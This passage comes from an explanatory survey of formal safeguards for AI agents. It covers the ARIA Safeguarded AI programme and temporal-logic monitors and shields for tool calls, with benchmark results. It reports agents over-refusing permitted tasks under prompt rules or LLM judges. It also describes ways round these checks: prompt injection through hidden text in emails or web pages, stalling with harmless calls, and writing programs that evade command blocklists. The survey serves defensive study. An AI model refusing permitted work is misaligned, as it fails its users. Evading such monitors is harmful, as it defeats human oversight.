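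Dalrymple answers that the isolated AI may make only factual claims about a policy, not arguments about values, because people settle the values earlier, when they write the specification. He would also penalise policies for moving the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI, and he would keep the model deliberately vague about human behaviour. If the model can't predict how people will react to a message, a plan to influence them could change the world a great deal in the worst case, so it scores worse than leaving them alone.

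Critics then asked how to measure "moving the world away from its course". Every useful action has side effects that spread, so the measure must permit such effects but still exclude propaganda. Unless someone can write that distinction down, the original problem remains in another part of the formula. The vague model also does not protect against someone who deliberately replaces it with a detailed model of how people respond to language. Dalrymple treats that as misuse, which he deals with separately.

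### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple has directed Safeguarded AI, a British research programme on these ideas at the government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When Yoshua Bengio joined as scientific director in August 2024, the German magazine t3n reported in *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* that the programme had a budget of £59 million over four years. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would check whether other AI agents were safe to use in areas such as transport and energy. t3n noted that such gatekeepers were still hypothetical and that formal verification worked only for fairly small systems.

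By April 2025, nine teams were working on methods for particular sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the two Oxford projects planned to use the model checker PRISM on AI that runs business processes. The other planned to use reinforcement learning to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Each covers one well-defined kind of system, so its world model is far easier to write than a model of everything a general-purpose agent might affect.

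In January 2026, Dalrymple told the Guardian that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems probably won't arrive in time, given the economic pressure, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*. He called controlling and limiting the damage the next best option.

### Temporal rules for tool calls

A more modest approach applies temporal rules to the tool calls of language-model agents. Each call is a separate event that software can record and can block before it takes effect. A rule such as "check the customer's identity before opening an order" can be written as a formula about a sequence of calls. This approach needs neither a world model nor analysis of the neural network.

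Some evidence suggests that logic does this job better than a second language model acting as judge. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, found that language models judge temporal rules less accurately when the relevant events are further apart and when there are more rules. Their system uses a language model only to label events and uses LTL for the temporal reasoning. Even small models used this way matched or beat leading models that judged alone. The system can audit old logs, monitor an agent at run time, and intervene when it predicts a violation.

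Three other systems block calls at run time. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which uses its own language of "before" and "after" rules instead of LTL. If the agent starts to write a forbidden call, a constraint solver detects it and makes the agent try again. On simulated customer-service tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models completed slightly more tasks.

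Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present ContrAgent, which uses LTLf, in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The table gives the share of permitted tasks the agent completed and the share of forbidden tasks it correctly didn't carry out.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
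|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Putting the rules in the prompt made the agent refuse too much, especially when there were many rules. With a weaker model, the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%, because its verdict doesn't depend on the model.

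These figures measure enforcement, which is the easy part once the rules are right. Xiao and colleagues built their formulas from the benchmark's own published procedures, so the test doesn't show how well they would handle a vague or incomplete manual. Similarly, Agent-C should achieve 100% compliance by design if the score uses the rules it enforces. Two of the three people behind ContrAgent work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives less weight to results such as Agent-C's because of their publication status, but counts Alamdari and colleagues' system as peer-reviewed.

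MENTOR handles more of the problem because it starts from a manual in plain English. It turns the LTL rules into a game against the environment, as a robot's shield does, and blocks any call after which the agent could no longer comply with the rules. It also suggests a call that would make progress. Without these suggestions, agents tended to keep repeating the blocked call.

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. The table shows some of their results.

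| Field | Language model | No shield | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 40% |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 61% |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 64% |
| Bank | Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% |
| Bank | Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% |

The gains are large for weak models, but the retail result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is within the margin of error. Even with the shield, GPT-5.4 mini failed at least one run in five on most retail tasks. The retail and airline tests come from a benchmark that the same team assembled, so an independent test would be useful.

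### Making an agent finish

A robot's shield can't enforce "eventually charge", but tool-calling agents, unlike robots, announce when they have finished. MENTOR treats this announcement as another tool call and blocks it while any duty remains open. "Eventually book the trip" then becomes a safety rule, "never finish before booking the trip". An agent could still avoid booking by making harmless calls forever, so MENTOR stops blocking the announcement after a fixed number of calls. ContrAgent instead reminds the agent of unfinished duties at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent ignores them.

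### Temporal rules in training

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same rules at run time and in training. An agent's compliance score is the weighted share of rules that its run satisfies, which makes this a graded, or "soft", use of exact formulas. The score can be high even if the agent breaks an important rule. In one of the paper's examples, the weights add up to 46.5, so breaking a single rule of weight 1 would still leave a score of 0.98.

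They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short tasks. The reward was half compliance with the temporal rules, a quarter correct answers and a quarter similarity to a reference solution. On patterns of tool use that it hadn't seen in training, the model's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5. These gains can't all be attributed to the temporal rules, because the reward also included the other two parts. The rules also shape behaviour only during training, so nothing stops the trained model from breaking them.

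At run time, the gentler setting blocks a forbidden call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it. This improved compliance for five of the seven models tested. A stricter setting, which ends the run after three violations of the same rule, produced the worst results for four of the seven, because the agent then has no chance to recover.

### What a rule about tool calls can't see

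Such rules cover an agent's tool calls but not what it writes. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on recorded attacks in which text hidden in an email or web page gives the agent new instructions. For GPT-4o, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. Across all 22 models, 82% of the attacks that still succeeded involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others worked through its written reply. Anand and colleagues say that MENTOR can't ensure that an agent's text is correct, so neither system addresses the manipulation that worried Dalrymple's critics.

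The approach also depends on tools with a narrow purpose. A call to "issue a refund" has a clear meaning and an amount that software can check. A general-purpose agent often has a tool that runs any command on a computer, and one such call can delete files, send money or start another agent. The labelling function would then have to determine what an arbitrary program does before it runs. An engineer could block a list of dangerous commands, but the agent could write a program that has the same effect without using any of them.
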